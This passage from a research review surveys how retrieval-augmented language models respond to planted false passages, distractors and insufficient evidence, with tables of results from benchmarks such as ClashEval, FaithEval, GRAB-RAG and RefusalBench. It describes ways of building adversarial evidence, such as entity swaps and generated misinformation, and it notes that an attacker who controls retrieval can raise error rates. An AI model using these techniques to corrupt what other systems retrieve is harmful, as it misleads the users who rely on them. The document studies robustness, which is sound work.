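| Two clean, one misleading | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| One clean, two misleading | 45.9% | 58.3% |
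| Three misleading | 56.8% | 56.3% |

Both models lost more than a third of their correct answers before they received any false passages. Yigit-Sert suggests that the clean passages, which came from an automatic search, may have been incomplete or noisy. Any reply that did not state the correct fact counted as an error, so a reply that no answer was found in the passages would have raised the override rate. The difference from the clean condition is a better measure of suggestibility, and with three misleading passages it is 19 percentage points for GPT-4o and 15 for Llama. One misleading passage among three added only three errors to GPT-4o's total.

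The confidence results support this reading. Yigit-Sert scored the wording of each wrong answer as 0 for hedged, 1 for neutral and 2 for assertive. "Confidence inflation" is the average score of the wrong answers in one condition minus the average with clean passages. With three misleading passages, it was about 1.6 for both models. Since the maximum score is 2, GPT-4o's errors with clean passages must have averaged below 0.4, and at least 60% of them were hedged. With three misleading passages, at least 60% of its errors were assertive. For instance, one model had correctly put the number of neurons in the human brain at about 86 billion, but after reading the false passages it answered 97 billion without qualification. The rise in confidence may therefore come from definite false answers replacing uncertain non-answers, rather than from the model wording the same mistake more assertively.

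### Diagnosing context compliance

Chen and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash 500 TruthfulQA questions, giving it the most common misconception about each question as its only context. It answered 15.0% correctly. They ran no closed-book test on these questions, so we can't tell how many right answers the misconceptions displaced. The model did not necessarily repeat the misconception in the other 85% of cases, since hedges and other wrong answers also counted as errors.

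They then tried a prompt that has Gemini first give the answer the context implies, then the answer from its own knowledge. Gemini compares the two, identifies the statement that causes any disagreement, checks it against established fact, and then gives a final answer. With this prompt, accuracy on the same 500 questions rose to 62.0%. Gemini could evidently reach the true answer to many of the questions it had missed, so the context is a more likely cause of those errors than a lack of knowledge.

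A model's written reasoning may not be what produces its answer. To test this, Chen and colleagues used a larger set of 2,250 questions with altered passages and inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning, containing a resolution to trust the context and a denial that any conflict existed. Gemini's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 28.0%, while the accuracy of three Claude models, from the 4.5 and 4.6 generations, hardly changed. The written steps therefore seem to control Gemini's answers, but there is no sign that they control Claude's. However, the inserted sentence contained an instruction as well as a false statement, so Gemini may partly have been following the instruction.

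Given an ordinary prompt, Gemini answered 84.9% of those 2,250 questions correctly with the original passages and 63.0% with the altered ones. The Claude models scored 76% to 79% with the altered passages. Gemini had written the alterations, which may have made them more likely to mislead it, so the gap between the two families is only weak evidence that Claude is less suggestible.

### Health questions

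*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) asked six models whether a treatment works. It used real web documents that human assessors had already classified as helpful (correct and credible) or harmful (contrary to medical consensus), along with synthetic documents meant to mislead. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 when the question was neutrally worded and the reader received at most one document.

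| Context | General health, GPT-4.1 | General health, GPT-5 | COVID-19, GPT-4.1 | COVID-19, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 81.6 | 86.3 | 86.3 |
| Helpful document | 98.2 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 94.8 |
| Harmful document | 37.7 | 43.4 | 70.3 | 80.2 |
| Most misleading synthetic type | 4.4 | 2.6 | 19.2 | 31.1 |

The averages include questions that the models got wrong closed-book, so they are not context biases. But GPT-4.1 answered almost nine in ten of the general health questions correctly closed-book, so the fall to 38% is far too large to be explained by gaps in its knowledge. The newer GPT-5 was only slightly more resistant on those questions.

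Both models held up better on the COVID-19 questions than on the general health questions. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers trained models more heavily against pandemic misinformation, but did not test this explanation. The COVID-19 documents came from early-pandemic news and the general health documents from the general web, so they may also have differed in how convincing they were. With only 22 COVID-19 questions and 27 on general health, differences between the sets could partly reflect the choice of questions.

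Adding a helpful document to a misleading one restored some of the lost accuracy. On general health questions whose wording leaned towards the truth, GPT-4.1 was right 1.7% of the time when it saw only a document of the most misleading type. With a helpful document added, it was right 39% of the time when the helpful document came first and 45% when it came second. In larger pools, accuracy depended largely on the balance of evidence. It was near 100% when eight of ten passages were helpful, but about 4% when eight were of the most misleading type.

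### When following the false passage counts as correct

*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) also plants false answers, but it counts a reply as correct when it gives the planted answer. For about 1,000 grade-school science questions, a language model wrote several paragraphs of fabricated evidence for a wrong option. The prompt tells the reader to use only the context. One passage supports the claim that a tree branch floats because wood is magnetic, so "wood is magnetic" is scored as correct.

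In FaithEval's test, GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the questions correctly with no passage. With fabricated passages, it gave the planted answer 47.5% of the time, a low score that Ming and colleagues regard as a lack of faithfulness. In ClashEval, it gave the planted answer to 61% of the questions it knew, a rate that Wu and colleagues regard as too high. A reader that always repeated the passage would score 100% on FaithEval's test and have the worst possible context bias in ClashEval, and the reverse would be true of one that always kept to accurate memories.

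Each scoring rule suits its prompt, since FaithEval tells the model to give the passage's answer, while ClashEval's standard prompt only provides the passage for the model to use. A "faithfulness" score and a "robustness" score therefore shouldn't be averaged, and a gain on one may be a loss on the other. Comparing two results requires checking which answer counted as correct, what the model was asked to do, and how often it was right without a passage. Longpre and colleagues' experiment belongs with FaithEval because they also treated the substituted answer as the ideal one.

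FaithEval has a separate test in which two documents disagree and the prompt tells the reader to answer "conflict" when that happens. GPT-4 models did so about 89% of the time on average, and Microsoft's small Phi-3 models about 6%. A reader that cannot detect a disagreement between documents is unlikely to succeed at the harder task of deciding which one is true.

### Limits of synthetic edits

An edited passage can still reveal the right answer. In one ClashEval question about a birthplace, GPT-4o answered "Kharkiv" with no document. Given a document that replaced the true answer, Simferopol, with "Simpsonsopolis", it answered "Simferopol", probably because it worked the name out from the joke or the surrounding text. The same thing seems to have happened more widely in Chen and colleagues' main test, where Gemini did better with altered passages (63.0%) than with none (44.7%). They note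 that many alterations left other evidence for the answer in place. A reader that avoids a planted error this way does so by reading the passage closely, not by trusting a correct memory over it.

Passages that a language model writes from scratch avoid these leftovers, but Chen and colleagues warn that they tend to be more predictable and more uniform in vocabulary than misinformation written by people. The errors can also be unrepresentative. A real page is more likely to contain an outdated dose or a popular myth than the correct dose multiplied by ten, and a popular myth may already be in the model's training data. If the model gives the myth as its answer without any context, the closed-book filter removes the question.

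In the health study, real harmful pages cut GPT-4.1's accuracy on general health to 38%, so the effect of false passages is not limited to synthetic text. But the most misleading synthetic documents cut it to 4%, and a test that used only those would greatly overstate the effect of an ordinary harmful page.

Context bias also does not measure how often a reader makes errors in everyday use. Wu and colleagues caution that their dataset contains far more false documents than a normal search would return. Suppose that 2% of the passages a system retrieves for questions it could answer from memory give a false answer. A reader with a context bias of 60% would then adopt a false answer on about 1.2% of those questions. An attacker who can choose what the system retrieves would make the 2% figure much higher.

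The closed-book filter introduces a smaller error because it lets through lucky guesses. If the model then misses the question when given the passage, the miss is usually counted as an effect of the passage. Repeating the closed-book question would show how often this happens. Counting only replies that match the planted answer, as ClashEval's breakdown does, reduces the problem, because a chance error will seldom match it. Few of these experiments include recent models, although Zhu and colleagues have given GPT-5.5 a wrong assertion preceded by a label.

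## Experiments that add passages without the answer

Distractors contain no answer to the question, true or false, but they can still change a reader's output, even though under Bayes' rule they should not. A page is about as likely to mention that the Tarnwick library stands on Mill Street whether the library opened in 1908 or 1921, so reading it should not change the odds between those years. This makes the results easier to judge than those for planted falsehoods, which require working out how far a careful reader would have shifted toward the falsehood. If a reader had the right answer, from memory or from another passage, and loses it when a distractor is added, the distractor has done harm. The exception is a reader told to answer only from its passages, which should decline when none of them contains the answer.

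### From random text to near misses

A reader can copy a date or name of the right type from a distractor, or infer a link that the text does not support. It can overlook a correct passage because a distractor resembles the question more closely. It can also reply that it is not sure when it would have answered correctly without the distractor. The table lists distractors roughly by how much they share with the question.

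| Type of distractor | Example for "In what year did the Tarnwick public library open?" | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Random text | "Basalt forms when lava cools quickly." | Losing track of the task, or declining |
| Same kind of fact, different subject | "The public library in Hexley opened in 1921." | Answering 1921 |
| Same subject, no year | "The Tarnwick public library stands on Mill Street." | Guessing, or declining despite knowing the year |
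| Same subject, unrelated year | "A fire damaged the Tarnwick public library in 1934." | Answering 1934 |
| Near miss | "The Tarnwick library moved to its present building in 1921." | Answering 1921 |
| Wrong answer, denied or hedged | "It is a misconception that the Tarnwick library opened in 1921." | Answering 1921 and ignoring the denial |

The last type is a borderline case because the passage names a false answer without asserting it. Retrievers favour close matches, so the distractors that reach a reader will tend to come from the lower rows.

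### Whether random passages help

An early study, *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023), added irrelevant information to grade-school arithmetic word problems and found that accuracy fell sharply. Telling the model to ignore irrelevant information helped, as did sampling several solutions and taking the most common answer. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) generated problems with precisely controlled distractors and found that they affected both the model's choice of reasoning steps and its arithmetic.

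In *The Power of Noise*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024) used 10,000 questions that people had typed into Google. For each question, they gave the reader model the Wikipedia passage with the answer and added either distractors, which were related to the question but didn't contain the answer, or passages drawn at random from Wikipedia. The table gives the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model when the correct passage was next to the question.

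| Passages added | Related distractors | Random passages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| 1 | 42.8% | 48.6% |
| 4 | 38.0% | 52.2% |
| 14 | 41.2% | 58.6% |
| 18 | 37.8% | 55.9% |

Adding one related passage without the answer lowered the model's accuracy by 14 percentage points, while adding 14 random passages made it slightly more accurate than it was with the correct passage alone. The effect of random passages also depended on where the correct passage was placed. When it was farthest from the question, adding 18 random passages reduced accuracy to 34.7%.

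In a more realistic test, the reader received whatever the retriever found, and adding random passages usually raised accuracy. The largest gain was about 7 percentage points, from roughly 19% to 25%. The paper's abstract gives the relative figure, 35%. Posts from Reddit and strings of random words also helped, so the gains cannot have come from information in the added text. Cuconasu and colleagues suggested that extra text might keep the model's attention from becoming too concentrated, but they did not establish this.

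Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, reproduced the effect and traced most of it to the experimental set-up. The original prompt told the model to answer in at most five tokens (words or pieces of words), let it decline by replying "NO-RES", and left out the formatting used with chat models. The software also cut off every reply after 15 tokens. Mazuryk and colleagues added the chat formatting, raised the cutoff to 100 tokens, and removed the five-token rule and the option to decline.

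| Model | Original prompt, no random passages | Original prompt, 14 random | Revised set-up, no random passages | Revised set-up, 14 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 60.9% | 61.0% | 81.3% | 78.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.6% | 67.9% | 87.0% | 85.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 75.9% | 72.4% | 85.7% | 84.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 71.3% | 68.6% | 85.7% | 83.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.6% | 52.3% | 87.1% | 86.8% |

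Llama 3's results show how misleading the original prompt could be. Given only the correct passage, the model mostly output a row of underscores followed by words such as "extract max 5 tokens", as if completing a form. Adding random passages made this less common, so accuracy rose by more than 50 points even though the model had not become better at reading the passage. With the revised set-up, random passages lowered accuracy slightly or not at all. Under a different wording that again allowed models to decline to answer, Qwen2.5 still gained about two points, but the other models did not improve overall.

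Random text therefore appears nearly harmless for these models when the prompt is sound, and there is little reason to add it on purpose. The evidence that related distractors cause harm is stronger, although Mazuryk and colleagues reproduced that harm only with the original prompt. That prompt may also partly explain the size of the drops in the first table.

### Three levels of relatedness

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *How Easily do Irrelevant Inputs Skew the Responses of Large Language Models?*, varied how closely a distractor relates to the question. They first recorded each model's closed-book answer. For "In what city was Julius Erving born?", about the basketball player, that answer was New York. They then picked a wrong city, Baltimore, and prepared three kinds of text:

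- Unrelated text was about someone else, such as a passage on C. J. Bonaparte's homes in and around Baltimore.
- Partially related text joined a paragraph about Erving that lacked his birthplace to a general introduction to Baltimore.
- Related text, which GPT-4 Turbo wrote, connected the two. One version described a memorable game that Erving played in Baltimore.

A retriever scored the related text about as high as the top Wikipedia results, so a real search could plausibly return similar text. The related text may contain invented events, but not the claim that Erving was born in Baltimore.

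The model then chose between its own earlier answer, the wrong one and "I'm not sure". The misrepresentation ratio is how often it switched to the wrong answer, and the uncertainty ratio is how often it said it was unsure. The table gives both ratios for questions from the PopQA question set.

| Model | Wrong answer, unrelated text | Wrong answer, partially related | Wrong answer, related | Unsure, unrelated text | Unsure, partially related | Unsure, related |
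|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 8.2% | 8.5% | 15.0% | 9.0% | 15.3% | 9.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5% | 10.0% | 22.5% | 72.3% | 59.2% | 28.3% |
| Gemini Pro | 5.3% | 5.9% | 10.3% | 74.2% | 58.8% | 45.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 72.2% | 85.1% | 83.5% | 5.6% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

For the three closed models, related text roughly doubled or quadrupled the rate of wrong answers compared with unrelated text. The uncertainty ratio shows that related text also made GPT-3.5 more likely to give an answer, right or wrong. GPT-3.5 kept its own answer about 49% of the time after related text, but only about 22% of the time after unrelated text, because it usually said it was unsure.

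Llama 2's figures are harder to interpret because it switched 72% of the time even after text that had nothing to do with Erving, which suggests that the list of options was itself a problem. A later comparison supports this. With three related distractors and one passage containing its own earlier answer, Llama 2 gave the wrong answer 42.4% of the time when choosing from a list, but only 14.1% of the time when it could reply freely. For GPT-3.5 the rates were 5.5% and 2.7%. Multiple-choice tests probably overstate how often distractors would mislead a reader in ordinary use.

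Wu and colleagues also tried the kind of instruction that had helped with arithmetic. They gave GPT-3.5 five distractors and two passages that supported an answer, and added the words "feel free to ignore irrelevant information". The misrepresentation ratio fell only from 6.1% to 5.7% on PopQA, and from 2.0% to 1.6% on a second set of questions. The rates were already low, which left little room for improvement, and "feel free to" is a weak command. But a model that mistakes a related passage for a relevant one would not ignore it even under a stronger instruction. Asking the model to think step by step raised the PopQA ratio to 10.1%, because the extra reasoning gave it more opportunity to argue from the misleading connection.

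### The distracting effect

Relatedness is only a rough guide, since two passages on the same topic can differ greatly in how often they mislead. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, proposed a score for individual passages. They give a reader a question and one passage that lacks the answer, and instruct it to answer only from the passage or else output "NO-RESPONSE". For question q and passage p, the score is

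DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

A score near 0 means the reader would almost certainly decline to answer, and a score near 1 means it would almost certainly answer. The calculation uses only the probability of the first token of "NO-RESPONSE", so the reader does not have to generate any text.

The score counts any answer as a sign of distraction, including a correct one from memory. Amiraz and colleagues therefore treat it mainly as a way to rank passages for the same question, reasoning that a tendency to answer from memory would raise all of those scores similarly. The measure is of limited use for the smallest Falcon model, which often answered when instructed to decline, so nearly every passage scored high.

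They collected passages for about 4,700 questions from four public datasets, using a language model to filter out any that contained or implied the answer. Some came from an ordinary search of Wikipedia, with and without a second model that re-ranked the results. Others came from a search that subtracted the vector for the correct answer from the vector for the question, which steers it towards the topic but away from the answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the rest, in four styles:

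| Style | Example |
|---|---|
| Related topic | For Abraham Lincoln's date of birth, a passage giving his son's |
| Hypothetical | For the traditional fifth-anniversary gift, a custom from an imagined ancient Rome |
| Negation | A wrong answer described as a common misconception |
| Modal | A wrong answer introduced with "may have" |

Ordinary search with re-ranking was the best single source of distracting passages. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, it supplied the most distracting passage, or tied for it, on 52% of questions. Higher-ranked passages were more distracting, and re-ranking made the top ones even more distracting. A better retriever finds the answer more often, but when it misses, the passages it returns are more likely to look like an answer. The generated "related topic" passages were among the least distracting, which suggests that many artificial distractors are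 easier to resist than real ones.

A near miss from a real search shows why. The question was when the cartoon *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network (April 2005). The search returned a true passage about a later English version, which started on the same channel on September 29, 2007. This passage scored 1.0 for all seven readers in the study. When the prompt contained both this passage and the one with the answer, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model gave the 2007 date.

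Amiraz and colleagues measured how well the readers agreed more generally by calculating rank correlations between their scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that two readers ranked the passages identically, and 0 that their rankings were unrelated. The correlations ranged from 0.47 to 0.76, and the lowest was 0.58 without the smallest Falcon model. The scores show that a passage which distracts one reader will probably distract others. Amiraz and colleagues also conclude that how distracting a passage is depends little on the reader, which seems too strong for correlations of this size. One passage, which named a wrong film and called it a misconception, scored 1.0 for the smaller Qwen model and 0.04 for the largest Llama.

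The score also predicts errors when the correct passage is present. The table gives accuracy on the Google questions with the correct passage alone, then the percentage points lost after adding a weak distractor (score below 0.2) or a hard one (above 0.8). Each loss is averaged over both orders of the two passages.

| Reader | Correct passage only | Loss with weak distractor | Loss with hard distractor |
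|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.6% | 3.2 points | 11.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.6% | 0.5 points | 6.7 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.1% | 1.0 points | 5.9 points |
| Falcon 3 3B | 78.5% | 4.4 points | 11.4 points |
| Falcon 3 7B | 84.1% | 2.6 points | 10.8 points |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 80.9% | 5.4 points | 11.5 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82.4% | 2.0 points | 8.7 points |

Hard distractors lowered every reader's performance by between 5.9 and 11.5 points, and the 70-billion-parameter model did only slightly better than the 8-billion one. Most weak distractors caused much smaller drops, so the presence of a second passage does not by itself explain the decline. Some hard distractors, in the negation and modal styles, named a wrong answer, and those results overlap with the experiments on planted falsehoods. Amiraz and colleagues also used hard distractors as training material, so the score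 can help with remedies as well as measurement.

### Competition or length

A prompt with one distractor is short, but real systems often supply many passages, and a reader might then fail simply because there is more to read. In *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) distinguished this effect from that of distracting content by holding the number and length of the passages fixed.

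Each prompt in Repantis and colleagues' main test contained 20 excerpts of about 50 words each, one of which had the answer. In the "hard" version, the other 19 excerpts, the distractors, were the top results of a keyword search for the question. The "far" version kept 4 of those and replaced the other 15 with low-ranked excerpts from the same collection. They removed any distractor that contained the answer's wording. If length alone caused the errors, the replacement should have made no difference. The table shows exact match, the share of replies identical to the reference answer after minor clean-up.

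| Reader | Correct excerpt only | 19 hard distractors | 4 hard and 15 far | Recovery (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 52.5% | 24.5% | 30.5% | 6.0 points (1.0 to 11.0) |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 51.5% | 22.0% | 26.5% | 4.5 points (−0.5 to 9.5) |

Phi-2 did better with weaker competitors, and Qwen probably did too, though its interval includes zero. The share of replies that contained the answer anywhere, a looser measure, rose by 7 points for Phi-2 and 9 for Qwen, with both intervals above zero. The two versions were almost the same length, so competition between passages must account for part of the loss.

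In this comparison, Phi-2 recovered only 6 of the 28 points it had lost, and Qwen only 4.5 of 29.5. The remaining loss is not all due to length, because the four strongest competitors were still in the prompt. A version with 19 far excerpts would have given a better estimate of the effect of length alone.

Both readers are also very small (Phi-2 has 2.7 billion parameters and Qwen has 1.5 billion), and all the questions came from one dataset. Qwen's gain in exact match disappeared with 80-word excerpts. The experiment is good evidence that competition matters, but its percentages may not hold for larger readers.

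### Passages about something else

A distractor can also change a model's judgment on a subject that the distractor never mentions. *Reading Too Much into Context* (Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) uses the term "passive exposure" for showing a model extra text before an otherwise unchanged task, with no instruction to use the text. In one experiment, five open-weight models accepted or rejected nine true and nine false claims about wind energy, with and without passages about other activities.

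The passages raised the average acceptance of false claims from 13.7% to 28.2%, and acceptance rose in all five models. Acceptance of true claims barely changed, from 88.6% to 88.8%. The increase was 14.22 percentage points larger for false claims, with a 95% interval of 5.16 to 22.96. The limited room for true claims to rise is probably only part of the reason. Odds have no upper limit, yet when calculated from the averages, the odds of accepting a true claim barely changed, while the odds of accepting a false claim rose by a factor of about 2.5.

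The passages were closer to the topic than they sound, however. For the false claim that the oil in a wind turbine's gearbox needs changing every 500 hours, the example passage described a sawmill conveyor whose gearbox often needed its lubricating fluid completely changed. The passage doesn't mention turbines, but someone who knew little about gearboxes might reasonably treat it as weak evidence by analogy. The analogy gives much less support to the paired true claim, that geared turbines need lubricating oil. If the other passages follow the same pattern, the 14-point difference reflects how closely they parallel the false claims and does not show that models are especially prone to accept false claims. A passage that paralleled the true claim, or neither claim, would have tested this.

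A shopping task in the same study gives clearer evidence, because the prompt determines the right answer. The models had to choose the cheapest product that met every requirement. In one case, a charger needed to supply at least 65 watts, and the cheaper of the two options supplied only 60. Zheng and colleagues added reviews that discussed packaging, labels and customer service. Across 24 such tasks, reviews that praised the wrong product or criticised the right one raised the average probability of a wrong choice from 9.1% to 19.9%.

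Which product a review was about mattered more than whether the review was positive or negative. Praise for the wrong product raised the probability of choosing it by 19.2 percentage points, and criticism raised it by 17.1. The increase ranged from under 4 points in the least affected model to about 30 in Mistral Small 3.2. Nothing in the reviews could justify any of these changes, so the whole shift counts as suggestibility.

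Zheng and colleagues tested closed models only on choices with no single right answer, such as whether to try a new way of folding greeting cards on ten sets first or on all eighty. Before answering, the model read a report about new procedures in unrelated industries. Reports of failures cut Claude Opus 4.7's rate of choosing the less cautious option by 40 points, and reports of success raised it by 42. GPT-5.6 Sol moved by 50 points after failures and 17 after successes. These shifts seem out of proportion to the evidence, although some extra caution after reading about failed procedures may be reasonable. Qwen3-32B, the only model they tested with thinking mode both on and off, moved 24 points further after reports of success when thinking was on.

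## Experiments that count abstentions

A reader can abstain when the retrieved passages do not settle the question. Experiments that count abstentions test whether the reader detects these cases.

An experiment has to count both the answers a reader gives when it should abstain and its abstentions on answerable questions, because a reader that declined every question would score perfectly on the unanswerable ones. In *Toward Robust RALMs* (2024), Park and Lee told several models to reply "unanswerable" if they could not find the answer in five retrieved documents. On Natural Questions, when the documents lacked the answer, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave that reply 2.8% of the time and Gemma, a model of the same size, 52.4%. But Gemma also replied "unanswerable" to 28.6% of the questions whose documents did contain the answer, compared with 0.7% for Llama 2.

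### When a context is sufficient

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the most widely used definition of when the passages are good enough. A context is sufficient for a question if some answer is plausible given the information in the context. A plausible answer must also be the right kind of thing, so the answer to a question about someone's birthplace must be a place.

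In one of their examples, the question is which country Ali lives in. The sentence "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient context because there is a Paris in France and another in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend makes the context sufficient, since no train runs from Texas to France.

The definition does not mention the true answer, so a context can be sufficient but false. Even if Ali had moved to Berlin, the two sentences would still support "France". Joren and colleagues left truth out deliberately, because a working system has to assess its passages without access to the right answer and because the reference answers in datasets are sometimes wrong. They do count inconclusive or contradictory information as insufficient, so the passage that dates the Tarnwick library to 1921 may stop being sufficient when a second passage gives 1908 and nothing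 indicates which is right.

They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to apply the definition at scale, after checking that its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 test cases. Even standard datasets contained many insufficient contexts. In Musique, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, 55.4% were insufficient.

Retrieval made all three of the leading models they tested abstain less often. Newer models have since replaced all three.

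| Model | Abstained without retrieval | Abstained with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

A fall in abstention is not a fault if the passages supply the answer. The paper does not name the dataset behind these rates. It reports the same 100% for Gemini on FreshQA, a set of questions about facts that change over time. A model without a source has good reason to decline such questions.

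The 115 human-labelled cases are more informative because they are split into 63 with sufficient context and 52 without.

| Model | Sufficient: right | Sufficient: abstained | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: right | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
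| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |

Claude and Gemini gave a wrong answer to more than a third of the questions on which they should have abstained or relied on memory. GPT-4o made errors about equally often with either kind of context. The table has no closed-book column, so it cannot show how many of these errors the passages caused. Each insufficient case also accounts for about two percentage points, so small differences between the models are unreliable.

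An answer given on insufficient context can still be right. On the larger datasets, the leading models were right in 35% to 62% of such cases. Joren and colleagues attribute most of this to questions the models could answer closed-book. In other cases, the question had only two possible answers, so a guess would often succeed, or the passages supplied one missing fact and the model could supply the rest. Abstaining whenever the context is insufficient would lose these right answers, so their method for withholding answers also uses the model's confidence.

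### Missing evidence and misleading evidence

Joren and colleagues compared contexts that have enough information with contexts that don't. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, added contexts that have enough information but are false. In Setiawan's benchmark, GRAB-RAG, the same reader gets each question four times, each time with a different set of five passages.

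| Context | The five passages | Response scored as right |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive | Five that come from the question's answer passages | Answer |
| Degraded | Three from the answer passages and two distractors | Answer |
| Missing | Five distractors | Abstain |
| Misleading | One altered answer passage and four distractors | Abstain |

The distractors were passages the retriever ranked highly. Most questions have only one or two answer passages, so the supportive and degraded contexts repeat those passages to fill the slots.

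For the question "Who sang 'I'm gonna run away from you'?", the answer passage describes Tami Lynn, born in 1942 in the Gert Town district of New Orleans. The altered version changes only her name, to Anne Archer, so it reads just as naturally and still seems to answer the question. Software made these swaps by entity substitution, as Longpre and colleagues had done, and checked that the true answer no longer appeared in the passage. It produced an acceptable swap for 202 of 500 questions from Natural Questions and 330 of 500 from HotpotQA, whose questions usually require combining two passages.

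The readers were Phi-4-mini, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, with 3.8, 7 and 8 billion parameters. Setiawan tested each of them under five policies:

- The basic prompt told the reader to answer using only the context and did not mention when to abstain.
- The abstention prompt added that it should abstain if the context did not contain enough information.
- The reasoning prompt told it to work through whether the context was sufficient before deciding.
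- The conflict check compared the answer from the abstention prompt with the reader's closed-book answer, and abstained if the two differed.
- The entailment check used a separate language model to see whether any passage contradicted the closed-book answer, and abstained if one did.

The table averages results over the six combinations of reader and dataset. Its last column covers only questions that the reader got right with supportive passages under the abstention prompt, so the abstention prompt scores zero there by construction.

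| Policy | Answered, evidence missing | Answered, evidence misleading | Answered, supportive passages | False abstentions, supportive passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 6% | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% |
| Abstention prompt | under 1% | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0% |
| Reasoning prompt | 0% | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% |
| Conflict check | under 1% | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
| Entailment check | under 1% | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

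With the abstention prompt, no reader answered more than 1% of the questions in either dataset when the evidence was missing. (The paper's introduction gives a looser limit of 3%.) Replacing one of the five distractors with an altered passage raised the average share of questions answered to 41.6%. The rest of the prompt was nearly the same, so the false passage caused almost all of that rise. Of the answers, 63% repeated the planted name or date and 3% were correct. The rest were counted as other wrong answers, which would include replies that gave only part of the planted name or date.

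The abstention prompt fails here because the reader has to judge only whether the context contains enough information to answer, and the Anne Archer passage does. The reader can check that from the prompt alone, but to find out that the name is false, it would need something from outside the passage, such as its own memory or a second source, and the four distractors do not mention the singer's name. Reasoning about sufficiency at greater length leads to the same conclusion. The small average gain from the reasoning prompt came almost entirely from Phi. Llama answered 74.3% of the misleading cases in Natural Questions with or without it.

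GRAB-RAG counts "Anne Archer" as an error, although every policy told the readers to use only the context, and a reader that obeys will give that name. The readers also answered only 12.0% of these questions correctly closed-book, and the best result for any reader and dataset was 32.7%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an instruction to abstain does not protect a small reader from a coherent false passage, but much weaker evidence that readers give up answers they know, which is what context bias measures.

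The false passage misled readers much more often in Natural Questions than in HotpotQA. With the abstention prompt, the average answer rates were 63% and 20%. Setiawan suggests that a swapped name breaks the chain of facts in a HotpotQA question, and that the reader may detect the inconsistency. A simpler reason may be that a HotpotQA question has two answer passages, but the misleading context contains only one, in altered form. Many of those contexts may therefore be insufficient as well as false, and a reader would be right to abstain even without detecting the swap. If so, the 63% from Natural Questions is the better estimate of the answer rate for contexts that are sufficient and false.

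Setiawan checked 200 of the swaps and judged 13% to be broken, including one that replaced the Dutch Empire with the Samuel Adams Brewery as the opponent of the Republic of Indonesia. Leaving these out slightly raised the rate of answering, so they do not explain the result.

### What a second look at memory gains and loses

The conflict check uses the reader's closed-book answer, generated without any passages, as a source of outside information. If the abstention prompt produces an answer, the system compares it with the closed-book answer. The system abstains if the two differ and the reader's stated confidence in the closed-book answer is at least 50 out of 100. With this check, the rate of answering from misleading passages fell from 41.6% to 13.3%.

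The check also discarded half of the correct answers that readers had drawn from supportive passages. When a reader's memory and a passage disagree, the check cannot determine which is wrong, and with memories this poor, it is often the memory. The check also does nothing when the reader gives no closed-book answer. Phi declined to answer 95% of the HotpotQA questions closed-book, and the check lowered its rate of answering from misleading passages only from 13.6% to 13.0%.

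The entailment check gave about the same protection but lost fewer right answers (31.0% instead of 49.8%). One reason may be that it does not require two answers to match word for word, and a correct answer can take several forms. But if the reader's memory and the altered passage agree on the same wrong name, the check finds no contradiction and accepts the false answer. Llama still answered 7.4% of the misleading cases in Natural Questions under this check, all incorrectly. Setiawan presents both checks as diagnostic tools and does not recommend them for use.

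Even the plain abstention prompt removed some correct answers. With supportive passages, it lowered the share of questions answered from 91.7% to 79.3%. Of the 378 answers it removed, 54% had been wrong and 46% had been correct.

### Noticing a flaw and naming it

Evidence can be defective without being missing or false. Muhamed and colleagues built RefusalBench to cover six kinds of defect, and tested more than 30 models and variants on it. They began with questions that leading models could answer from the original passages, so that later failures would come from the defect. Language models then rewrote each question and its passages, following one of 176 written recipes. For example, one original question was when the East India Company took control of India. The rewrite changed the name to "the company" in the question and added a mention of the Dutch East India Company to the passage,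 so the question no longer had a single answer.

Four models wrote these cases, and a case entered the benchmark only if all four approved it. This rule was necessary because some of the models were very lenient checkers, and GPT-4o approved nearly everything in the single-passage set. A human expert reviewed 180 cases from each half of the benchmark and accepted 93.1% of the single-passage cases and 88.3% of the multi-document cases.

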